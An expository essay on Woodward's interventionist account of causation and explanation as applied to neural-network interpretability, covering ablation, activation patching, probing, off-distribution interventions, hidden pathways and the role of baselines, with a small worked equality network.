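# Interventionist Causal Explanation and Neural Networks

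## Causal explanation by intervention, and how it applies to a neural network

Interventionism is a theory in the philosophy of science which holds that X causes Y if some suitable manipulation of X would change Y. To explain an outcome, on this theory, is to show how it would have differed had its causes been different. The philosopher James Woodward has done most to develop the theory, notably in *Making Things Happen* (2003), and it has much in common with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models. Woodward took his early examples from physics and econometrics, but the theory now also applies to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers change numbers inside a running network, record what happens to the output, and conclude that some part of the network causes or explains a behaviour. Whether that conclusion follows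 depends on what it takes for something to be a cause or an explanation.

A neural network is a long calculation. It starts from numbers that encode an input, such as a picture or text, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, often max(0, n), which turns a negative sum into zero. A unit's output on a given input is called its activation. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs are good enough.

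### Known weights, unexplained behaviour

Anyone with a network's weights can print every one of them, record every activation and repeat any run exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) grants that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a system. Yet *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, reports that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. They need only design the training process to get a capable system.

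Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a philosophical thought experiment in which neuroscientists can record and alter any brain activity with limitless precision. Many writers have argued that such scientists would still be a long way from explaining thought. Researchers now have roughly that kind of access to neural networks, but this access has not been enough to explain them. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, argue that one could write out a whole language model as a single giant function, but the formula would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They call the assumption that such a formula would be explanatory the re-description fallacy.

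### Woodward's minimal criterion

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) states a minimal criterion for causation, called M*. Let X and Y be variables, meaning quantities or properties that can take more than one value. X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if at least one intervention that changed the value of X would also change the value of Y. An intervention is, roughly, a manipulation that sets X and affects Y, if at all, only through X. A variable that meets the criterion is a *difference-maker* for Y.

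M* is deliberately weak, since one pair of values and one intervention are enough to satisfy it. Woodward also considers a stricter version, which requires all interventions that make the chosen change in X to make the same change in Y, and he regards neither version as more correct. M* also does not determine how good an explanation a causal claim provides. Two claims can both satisfy M* while one is far more informative, for instance because it describes the cause at a better level of detail.

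For explanation Woodward asks for more than a bare causal claim: answers to what-if questions, that is, questions about how the outcome would have differed had something else been different. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Textbooks derive the formula

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. Double the charge and the field doubles; double the distance and it halves. The same method of derivation gives the field for a wire bent into a circle, or for a sphere. It also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

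On an older account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave in 1948, to explain a phenomenon is to deduce it from general laws together with statements of the initial conditions. The derivation for the wire fits this account because Coulomb's law is among its premises. However, *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) repeats a well-known counterexample that fits it too. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy; John Jones regularly takes them; therefore John Jones avoids pregnancy. The deduction is valid and the generalisation is true, but the pills have nothing to do with it. We can see this by asking what would have happened without the pills, since Jones still would not have become pregnant. Woodward concludes that explanation can do without laws, provided that it rests on a generalisation that continues to hold when someone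 intervenes on the conditions it mentions.

### Displaying a dependence

A complete list of weights does not count as an explanation, partly because, as Woodward argues, establishing that an explanation exists in principle is different from displaying it. If fundamental physics fixes every movement of the stock market, pointing this out does not explain any of those movements. Richard Feynman remarked in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the behaviour of electrons. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for what he lacked, an explicit account of the factors on which superconductivity depends. Woodward considers the difference objective, like the difference between knowing that a proof exists and writing it down.

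Neural networks fit this distinction awkwardly. Nobody has derived a share price from particle physics, whereas a single run of a network is a complete derivation of its output. Woodward even allows that a displayed derivation may be one that no human can follow, so the weights are more than a promise of an explanation. But a run gives the output for only one input, and each new what-if question needs another run. Woodward wants an explanation from which one can read off what the output depends on and how, which a collection of separate runs does not provide.

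White and d'Avila Garcez make a similar criticism of a popular way of explaining automated decisions. A bank's system refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and the bank tells him that he would have got it with an income of $35,000. This correctly answers one what-if question, but Mr Jones still doesn't know whether income made any difference below $35,000, or whether $34,000 and a business degree would have been enough. They argue that a satisfactory explanation needs both answers to such questions and an approximately true equation that supports those answers.

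### A network as a causal model

Applying M* to a network requires specifying the network's variables and what counts as an intervention on them. The usual tool is a deterministic causal model, which is a set of variables with one rule for each that determines its value from the values of others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network this way. The input X comes from outside, the first layer of activations is H₁ = f₁(X), the second is H₂ = f₂(H₁), and the output is Y = f₃(H₂). An intervention replaces one of the rules, most simply with a constant, and everything downstream is then computed from the new value by the original rules.

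A smaller case allows every step to be checked by hand. The *equality network* takes four inputs, x1 to x4, each of them 0 or 1, and its task is to determine whether two pairs show the same relation. The right answer is "same" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and "different" if only one pair is equal. The network has four hidden units:

- H1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and H2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- H3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and H4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

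Write a for H1 + H2 and b for H3 + H4. Then a is 1 if the first pair is unequal and 0 if it is equal, and b does the same for the second pair. The output is

Y = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b),

and the answer is "same" when Y is at most 0.

| Input (x1, x2, x3, x4) | a | b | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (both pairs equal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 (both pairs unequal) | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | same |
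| 1, 0, 1, 1 (one pair unequal) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | different |

|a − b| alone would separate the cases, so a right answer does not require the term 0.99(a + b). That term makes Y take different values for the two kinds of "same", so Y carries more information than the answer.

This network simplifies one that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand. Theirs has a second hidden layer where the formula above has |a − b| and a + b. Their paper prints the last weights as +0.99, but with that sign two unequal pairs would give Y = 1.98 and therefore the wrong answer. The corresponding formula in the longer paper by Geiger and colleagues correctly has a minus sign.

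We can now apply M* to x1 and H1. If x2 is 0, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises H1 from 0 to 1. If x2 is 1, H1 stays at 0 whatever x1 is. So x1 causes H1 when x2 is 0 but not when x2 is 1, which is why M* needs its clause about B.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is the simplest intervention researchers perform on networks. They run the network normally, then run it again on the same input, overwrite a chosen unit's activation with zero, and let the calculation continue from there. They then compare the two outputs. In the equality network, the input 1, 0, 0, 0 gives H1 = 1, Y = 0.01 and the answer "different". Setting H1 to zero lowers Y to 0 and changes the answer to "same", so H1 is a difference-maker for the answer on that input.

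On the input 0, 0, 0, 0 the same ablation changes nothing, because H1 is already zero. H1 is still causally relevant there, since setting it to 1 would change the answer from "same" to "different", and under M* one such change is enough. An ablation tests only one value, so a null result shows only that this value and the actual one give the same output. A common variant, mean ablation, replaces the unit's value with its average over a set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

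Activation patching takes the replacement value from another run of the same network. (Other names for the technique, or for versions of it, are interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.) Heimersheim and Nanda describe it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, here "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
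2. Choose which activations to replace, for example the outputs of one layer.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
5. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat for the other parts of the model.

Ablating the chosen activations would disturb the output if they carried any relevant information, such as that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum. In the patched run, only the landmark changes, so an effect points to the parts of the model that handle the landmark.

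In the equality network, we can patch H1 and H2 to test what they carry. We save their values from a run on 1, 0, 1, 0, where both pairs are unequal and the answer is "same". We then put those values into a run on 0, 0, 0, 0, where both pairs are equal and the answer is also "same". In the patched run, a is 1 and b is 0, so Y is 0.01 and the answer is "different". This is what we would expect if H1 and H2 carry the relation between the first two inputs. If they carried the final answer, the patch would not have changed it, since both original runs gave "same".

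### Features, circuits and simpler models

In large networks a single unit rarely has one clear meaning, so researchers look for *features* instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, often as a direction in the space of its activations, with many units contributing. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out some behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers found features for Texas that seemed to lie between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed these and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment answers a what-if question about an intermediate step that the model never writes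 down. However, the team reports that its method for tracing such steps gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

*Causal abstraction* is the relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one when matching interventions on both have matching effects. A simpler model of the equality network has just two variables between input and answer, "first pair equal?" and "second pair equal?". The first corresponds to H1 and H2 taken together, and the second to H3 and H4. In the patch above, H1 and H2 took on values from an unequal pair. The matching move in the simpler model is to switch "first pair equal?" from yes to no, and there too the answer becomes "different". If such matches hold throughout, the simpler model is a faithful summary of the network, and it displays in two steps a dependence that one would otherwise have to dig out of the weights. (Geiger,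 Harding and Icard go further and use the relation to say what it is for a system to carry out a computation.)

### Reading information out of a network

Some research on the insides of networks does not involve intervention. In *probing*, researchers train a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that property. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against inferring from this that the network's behaviour depends on the information.

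This inference confuses correlation with causation. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both, but, as Woodward observes, moving the dial neither causes nor prevents a storm. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would think the pond represents the word.

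Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, caught the mistake in a setting where they could write down the tempting hypothesis exactly. They trained small transformers (the design behind most current language models) to find a digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the position of the digit. The textbook method is to compute B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder on division by B. The networks got 99.83% of new cases right. Linear probes on the activations at the place in the prompt where D stands recovered the quotient N/Bᴰ almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect prediction. It looked as if the networks had learned the textbook method. (One warning sign was that probes also did well on *untrained* copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well.)

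They then patched the model, replacing what the output positions receive from the D position with the values from another prompt. When the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the output switched to the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. If the quotient had been travelling along this route, changing N or B would also have affected the answer. The experiment rules out only one natural route, though a wider search also found that N, B and D reach the output by mostly separate paths and combine late.

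The gap is sometimes narrower. In *Decodability is not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions falsely. They compared the features that weigh most in the probe with those to which the model's answer is most sensitive, and found that only about 12% were on both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the team chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Weight in the probe was thus a weak guide to what the model uses, and measuring how weak required an intervention.

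## When changing an activation is a fair causal test

An experiment supports a causal conclusion only if the experimenter made the right kind of change. If patients start a new drug and an exercise programme in the same week, we can learn little about the drug from their recovery. Woodward's definition of an intervention excludes such cases. Older theories of this family gave human action a central role, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* recounts. Woodward's definition doesn't mention an agent, so a change made by a line of code can qualify.

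### Four conditions on an intervention

In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward treats whatever does the changing as a variable in its own right, I. It counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I overrides X's other causes, so that X depends on I alone.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X.
4. I is independent of Y's other causes, meaning those that reach Y by a route that bypasses X.

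Let X be taking a drug and Y be recovery. The second condition fails if patients in the untreated group can buy the drug themselves. The third fails if being handed a pill makes patients hopeful and hope speeds recovery. The fourth fails if the doctor picks the fitter patients for treatment. White and d'Avila Garcez use a later version of the list, in which the fourth condition requires I to leave the relation between Y and its other causes unchanged.

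Overwriting an activation meets all of these conditions. In the equality network, the code that writes 1 into H1 causes H1 to be 1 and discards whatever x1 and x2 would have produced there. H2, H3 and H4 keep their values, so any later change is due to H1. The researcher runs the same input with and without the edit, so Y's other causes are identical in the two runs, whereas a drug trial can only make them similar on average. No weights change, so the later version of the fourth condition also holds. Some methods add a vector to an activation instead of overwriting it, but on any single run this has the same effect as overwriting the activation with the sum.

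However, researchers often want to know about a concept that the activation is said to carry, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. They can only change the activation's numbers and hope that this changes the concept and nothing else. If the same numbers also carry the tense of the verb, the edit can also affect the output through tense, and the third condition fails.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this problem for causal probing, in which researchers alter a property where a probe has detected it and watch the model's behaviour. Stronger alterations may remove the property more completely but also do more "collateral damage" to other representations. It is then hard to tell whether removing the property or damaging the other representations changed the behaviour.

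### Fat-handed, ambiguous and off-distribution changes

A manipulation is *fat-handed* if it also changes other causes of the outcome, like a thick finger that presses two keys. Suppose we want to know whether the relation between x1 and x2 matters to the equality network. We run it on 0, 0, 0, 0 and copy in all four hidden units from a run on 1, 0, 1, 0. The answer stays "same", as if the relation made no difference. But we have changed the second pair's relation too, and the two changes cancel out. Copying only H1 and H2, as in the earlier patch, gives "different". (On a more radical view, every change to a feature is fat-handed, because the underlying neurons must change with it.)

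A change is *ambiguous* if it can be made in several ways that have different effects. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines analysed this problem in 2004 using total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. LDL promotes heart disease, and HDL was thought to protect against it. Two trials could lower total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease, because one lowered LDL and the other lowered HDL. This could happen even if neither trial disturbed anything besides cholesterol, since "lower total cholesterol" doesn't specify which kind to lower.

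The equality network also has ambiguous variables, such as "the first pair contains a 1". This is false for the input 0, 0, 0, 0. We can make it true by changing the input to 1, 0, 0, 0, which changes the answer to "different", or to 1, 1, 0, 0, which leaves the answer as "same". We need a better variable here, because more careful editing would not remove the ambiguity.

An *off-distribution* activation is an internal state that an intervention creates but ordinary inputs do not produce. None of the examples so far involved one, since every state in them belongs to some real input. But a researcher can create one even by setting a single unit to an exact value. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg gave an early warning of this in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018). The activations in a layer are correlated in complicated ways, and editing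 them directly can break the correlations and leave values that no input could produce.

### Patching one unit at a time

For example, the base input, which we run and edit, could be 0, 1, 0, 0, and the source input, which supplies the new values, could be 1, 0, 0, 0. In both, the first pair is unequal, the second pair is equal, and the answer is "different". If we copy the network's encoding of the first pair's relation from source to base, the network's answer should not change.

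| Copied from the source | H1, H2 | a | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.01 | different |
| H2 only | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| H1 only | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.02 | different |
| both | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.01 | different |

Copying H2 alone changes the answer. This is a fair test of H2, and it shows that H2 makes a difference on this input. The result would mislead someone who thought H2 carried the relation between x1 and x2, because that relation is the same in source and base. The edit puts the network into the state it would have for an equal pair.

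Copying H1 alone gives the expected answer, but it leaves H1 and H2 both at 1. No input produces that state, because H1 is positive only if x1 is larger than x2, and H2 only if x2 is larger than x1. Whether the state should count as an equal or an unequal pair depends on how we define the coarse variable. Y is 0.02, a value it does not take on any of the sixteen inputs, but a researcher who looked only at the answer would not notice the problem. Copying both units gives the expected answer without this problem.

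The network's behaviour on its inputs doesn't determine its behaviour in a state like (1, 1). Suppose we add one unit, K = max(0, H1 + H2 − 1), and subtract it from Y. K is zero on all sixteen inputs, so every answer stays the same. But copying H1 alone now gives K = 1 and Y = −0.98, so the network answers "same", the opposite of the original network's result in the same patching experiment.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) contains a similar case. An intervention put a small network into a state that no input could produce, and the researchers trained the network to output, in that state, what a simpler causal model prescribed. After the update, the network matched the causal model under every intervention tested, and its ordinary behaviour was unchanged.

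### How patching leaves the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that states like (1, 1) are to be expected. If the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r, one natural state lies at distance r to the right of the centre and another at distance r above it. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge of the disc.

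The general theorem covers any number of units. Let M be the set of natural activations, and let Iₖ be the set of values that unit k takes somewhere in M. Then patching never leads out of M if and only if

M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d,

which means that M contains every combination of the values its units take separately. The proof in the less obvious direction builds an arbitrary combination step by step. For each value in it, some natural state has that value in the right place. Start from one of these states and patch in the other values one after another. If no patch ever leaves M, the finished combination must lie in M too. For a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), only a box with sides parallel to the axes passes this test. The theorem does not say that every patch goes astray, only that some will if one tries enough of them.

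In the equality network, (H1, H2) can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), but no input produces (1, 1). Copying a value into only one unit can produce (1, 1). Taking the new value from a real run is not enough by itself to prevent this, since the 1 we copied into H1 also came from a real run. Copying H1 and H2 together always yields a state that some input produces, because the two pairs of inputs vary independently. The simpler model that Geiger and colleagues use has one variable for both units, so testing it never requires copying one alone.

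Grant and colleagues then measured the shift for three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds to an activation the difference between the average activations of two classes.
- Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. Researchers can put the reconstruction in place of the original.
- Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns new coordinates for the space of activations, so that some of them carry a chosen variable of a simpler causal model, and then patches those coordinates.

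The team tested the first two methods on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the third in an existing experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because an activation can be unnatural but harmless.

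### Harmless and pernicious departures

The simplest harmless departure is one that the next layer cancels out. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and adding v has no effect. In the equality network, moving (H1, H2) from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) creates a state that no input produces, but the output stays the same because it depends only on the sum H1 + H2, which is still 1. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from a single matrix to everything after the edited layer. They add that such a change can still undermine a claim about the individual weights, because their separate contributions change.

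The departures they call pernicious activate *hidden pathways*, parts of the network that are silent on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. The unit K above is one. Their own example has four input values h₁ to h₄ and three units, whose outputs add up to a score:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

A positive score means class A. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score 0. On all four, u₃ is silent. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where u₁ and u₂ are zero but u₃ is 0.5. The network now answers "A", as the researcher hoped, by means of a unit that no natural A ever activates. (In the second B state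 the shift works through u₁, which natural inputs do use.)

Moving the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural A states silences u₃, and the network no longer answers "A". Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the departure from natural states produced the effect. They are right, but the new point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), isn't a natural state either, which shows that a point between natural states need not be natural.

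An intervention can also have *dormant* effects, which appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the altered state still leads to "A" as long as a context signal stays below 0.75. Above that, the network switches to a third class, which normally requires a signal of at least 1. Because nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their interventions stray from the network's normal activations and to repeat them in varied contexts.

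They also tried to reduce the straying by adding a *counterfactual latent loss* to the objective DAS uses to learn its coordinates, which normally rewards only the right answer after patching. The new loss penalises the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. In the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

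One version of the penalty applies only to departures along the causally relevant directions. On an artificial task with ten classes, training DAS with this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy after patching went from 99.7% to 99.9%. The coordinates it found also transferred better to unseen classes. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in how well they transferred. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that hidden pathways are gone, because the penalty applies to harmless and pernicious departures alike.

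### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers already disagreed about hidden pathways. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that patching a *subspace*, a chosen set of directions in activation space, can create an illusion.

Suppose that one unit, p, is 1 or 0 depending on the property of interest but has no effect on anything later in the network. Another unit, q, would affect the output but is always 0. Patching either unit alone does not change the output. But patching along the diagonal between them, from a run with (p, q) = (1, 0) into a run with (0, 0), does change it, because the component of (1, 0) along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), which sets q to 0.5. The diagonal appears to carry the property and cause the behaviour, although no single part of the network does both. A method such as DAS, which searches for any direction that produces the expected output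 when patched, could easily select it.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, disputing how common such cases are in practice. The question was hard to settle because nobody knew which successful patches in a real network worked through the right mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit fires only if a signal exceeds its highest value on any of the test prompts, so the models' answers to those prompts did not change. The researchers then patched the models to change a pronoun ("he" or "she") or a verb ("is" or "are"). Whenever a patch succeeded, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer then changed back, the patch had worked through the wrong mechanism.

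DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on them, except when the design kept every unit within its natural range. On the verb task, at most 7% of its successes in GPT-2 small, the smallest model, depended mainly on the pathways, apparently because the natural signal there is strong.

In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem. At most 0.8% of successful patches of the standard kinds relied heavily on later units being outside their normal range. They also forced DAS to avoid both the direction it had originally found and the strongest direction of variation in the activations. In Pythia-6.9B it still succeeded 2,232 times, without ever relying on out-of-range units. Liu and Chen take this to mean that the real signal is spread over many directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued. The exception was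 Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes of restricted DAS on the verb task looked suspicious.

So the illusion does occur, but it seems to rarely affect ordinary patching on these simple tasks. This conclusion covers only pathways that push individual units out of their normal range. When Liu and Chen tested their check on planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of these, but at most 2.6% of pathways in which each unit looks normal and only the combination is unusual.

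### Keeping interventions natural

Liu and Chen found that a patched activation's distance from natural ones is a poor guide to whether the patch worked through the right mechanism. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a check based on this distance into a software library. It labels a patch pernicious if the activation is far from the natural range and has a large effect, but a real cause can have a large effect too. Liu and Chen scored several distance measures by how often each ranks a wrong-mechanism success as more unnatural than a genuine one, where guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie *closer* to natural activations. A plausible reason is that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change in the activation change the decision. The measure in Nadaf's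 library did better in some settings and worse in others.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of activity downstream of the edit. It reruns the patched network while holding each later unit within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 or more on pathways with out-of-range units, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on unusual combinations in the three larger models. Liu and Chen also penalised unnatural downstream activity during DAS training. In GPT-2, this reduced the share of pronoun successes that depended on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate dropped only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

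Other recent work tries to move activations only through regions the model normally uses. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B. The average activations for the seven possible answers lie in order around a loop. Moving an activation from one day to another in a straight line cuts across the loop, and the model's answer jumps between days that are not neighbours. Moving it along the loop takes the answer through the days in order. Across four such tasks, the model's outputs stayed on average 2.8 times closer to its natural outputs along the curve than along the straight line. This is evidence that the curve matters to the computation, although Liu and Chen's results show that a natural-looking output can come from an unnatural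 route. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) takes a more general approach. It trains a separate model on a network's activations, and that model can then keep edited activations realistic without researchers having to know the shape in advance.

Some researchers now report how far their interventions move activations from their natural values, as Grant and colleagues asked. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, gives the size of its edits at each depth, which is at most 0.6 of the natural spread between prompts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds a useful control. Its interventions on Google's Gemma 3 shifted activations by similar amounts at several positions in the text, but only those at one position had the causal effect, a difference that general disruption would not explain.

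### What an unnatural intervention can still show

One could reply that this is not a problem, because an intervention does not have to be natural. Biologists learn what a gene does by deleting it, even if no wild animal lacks it. Woodward's minimal criterion does not require that the state an intervention creates ever occur on its own. In the equality network with the extra unit, copying H1 alone shows that K can change the answer, which is a true causal claim about the network.

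The reply is right about such claims. But K plays no part in the network's answers to actual inputs, so the experiment does not explain those answers. Grant and colleagues therefore hold that whether a departure does harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Liu and Chen agree, and note that someone who claims only that a subspace is *sufficient to control* a model's behaviour may not care which route the control takes. An engineer who wants a model to stop producing insults can accept a hidden pathway, provided it works in every context that matters. But a researcher who claims that the model normally uses a certain direction to choose a pronoun needs the intervention to work through the model's normal pathway.

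The choice of interventions is therefore part of the claim. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* makes this explicit for tests that swap randomly chosen parts of a network's state between two runs. The score measures how well a simpler model matches the network under mild disturbance when each part has a 10% chance of being swapped, and under much more severe disturbance when the chance is 50%. A simpler model can pass one test and fail the other.

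## Causes and contrasts: what a component is compared with

An intervention replaces a cause's actual value with a particular alternative, and the result can depend on which alternative. Suppose a railway switch has three settings: "broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" takes it slowly to the station, and "express" takes it there fast. Someone sets the switch to local and the passengers arrive. Setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive. Setting it to local rather than express did not cause them to arrive, although it did cause them to arrive slowly.

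Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, uses this case to argue that causal claims have the form *C rather than C\* caused E rather than E\**. Such a claim is true, roughly, if E\* would have happened had C\* happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, the idea of contrasting the cause with an alternative came from Christopher Hitchcock's work in the 1990s, and the idea of contrasting the effect with an alternative came from Bas van Fraassen's work on explanation. Hitchcock gives an example of a contrast in the effect in *Contrastive Explanation* (2012). Hunger may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than the pear.

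Woodward accepts the contrastive form too, because any manipulation changes a cause to some specific other state. In a neural network, specifying that state is unavoidable. A spark can simply fail to occur, but the next layer always takes a number from H1 as input, so "the network without H1" is undefined until someone supplies a replacement number, C\*.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, adds that explaining why E happened rather than F requires citing a cause of E that has no counterpart in the case where F happened or would have happened. Smith's untreated syphilis caused his paresis, a late complication of the disease, but if Jones had syphilis too, this doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. Lipton also imagines a god who supplies a complete deduction, from the laws of nature, of why a car is belching black smoke. The deduction may be of little help, since many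 of the causes it lists are also needed for the engine to run at all. Someone who wants to repair the car would do better to ask why it is smoking rather than running normally. A full printout of a network's run has the same defect as the god's deduction.

Lipton says that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself. We cannot do this with Smith, so we compare Smith with Jones instead, but an ablation comes very close to the ideal. Lipton also leaves open what counts as the "counterpart" of a cause. In activation patching, the counterpart is easy to identify because it is the same component in the other run.

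Patching finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts, as in the example of the Colosseum and the Louvre. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss a part that only detects that the answer should be a country.

### Six baselines for one unit

An activation's *baseline* is the alternative value with which researchers compare it. The table lists six common kinds of baseline and applies each to H1 in the equality network, using the input 1, 0, 0, 0. On this input, H1 is 1, Y is 0.01 and the answer is "different".

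| Baseline | Value given to H1 | What-if question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if H1 added nothing to the sum? | same |
| Mean | 0.25, its average over all 16 inputs | What if H1 made its average contribution whatever the input? | different (Y = 0.0025) |
| Noise | 1 plus a random number | What if something blurred H1's signal? | different |
| Resampled | its value on an input drawn at random | What if H1 had responded to some other input? | same in three draws of four |
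| Matched input | 0, its value on 0, 0, 0, 0 | What if H1 had responded to an equal first pair? | same |
| Optimised | the constant that does least damage over all inputs | How well could the network do if H1 were the same for every input? | same (the constant is 0) |

H1 is 1 only when the first pair is 1, 0, which is true of a quarter of the inputs. Its mean is therefore 0.25, and a random draw gives 0 three times out of four. Noise has no effect because any value of H1 other than exactly 0 makes Y positive here, so even enormous noise leaves the answer at "different". (In language models, researchers usually add the noise to the input rather than to the component. Adding it to x1 gives the same result.)

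Over all 16 inputs, mean ablation changes the answer more often than zero ablation, although zero ablation seems harsher on this one input. Zero ablation changes the answer on the four inputs that begin with 1, 0. Mean ablation changes it on eight different inputs, those whose first pair is equal, because the network treats even 0.25 as a sign of an unequal pair.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. It describes the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. On our input, H1 is the average, 0.25, plus a deviation of 0.75, and mean ablation removes the 0.75.

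Replacing a component with its mean also requires specifying what the mean is taken over. H1's average over the inputs with an equal first pair is 0, and replacing H1 with that mean does change the answer. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence when damaging a model's weights. Replacing them with the average of the whole matrix had almost the same effect as replacing them with zero, but using row and column averages changed the generated text more.

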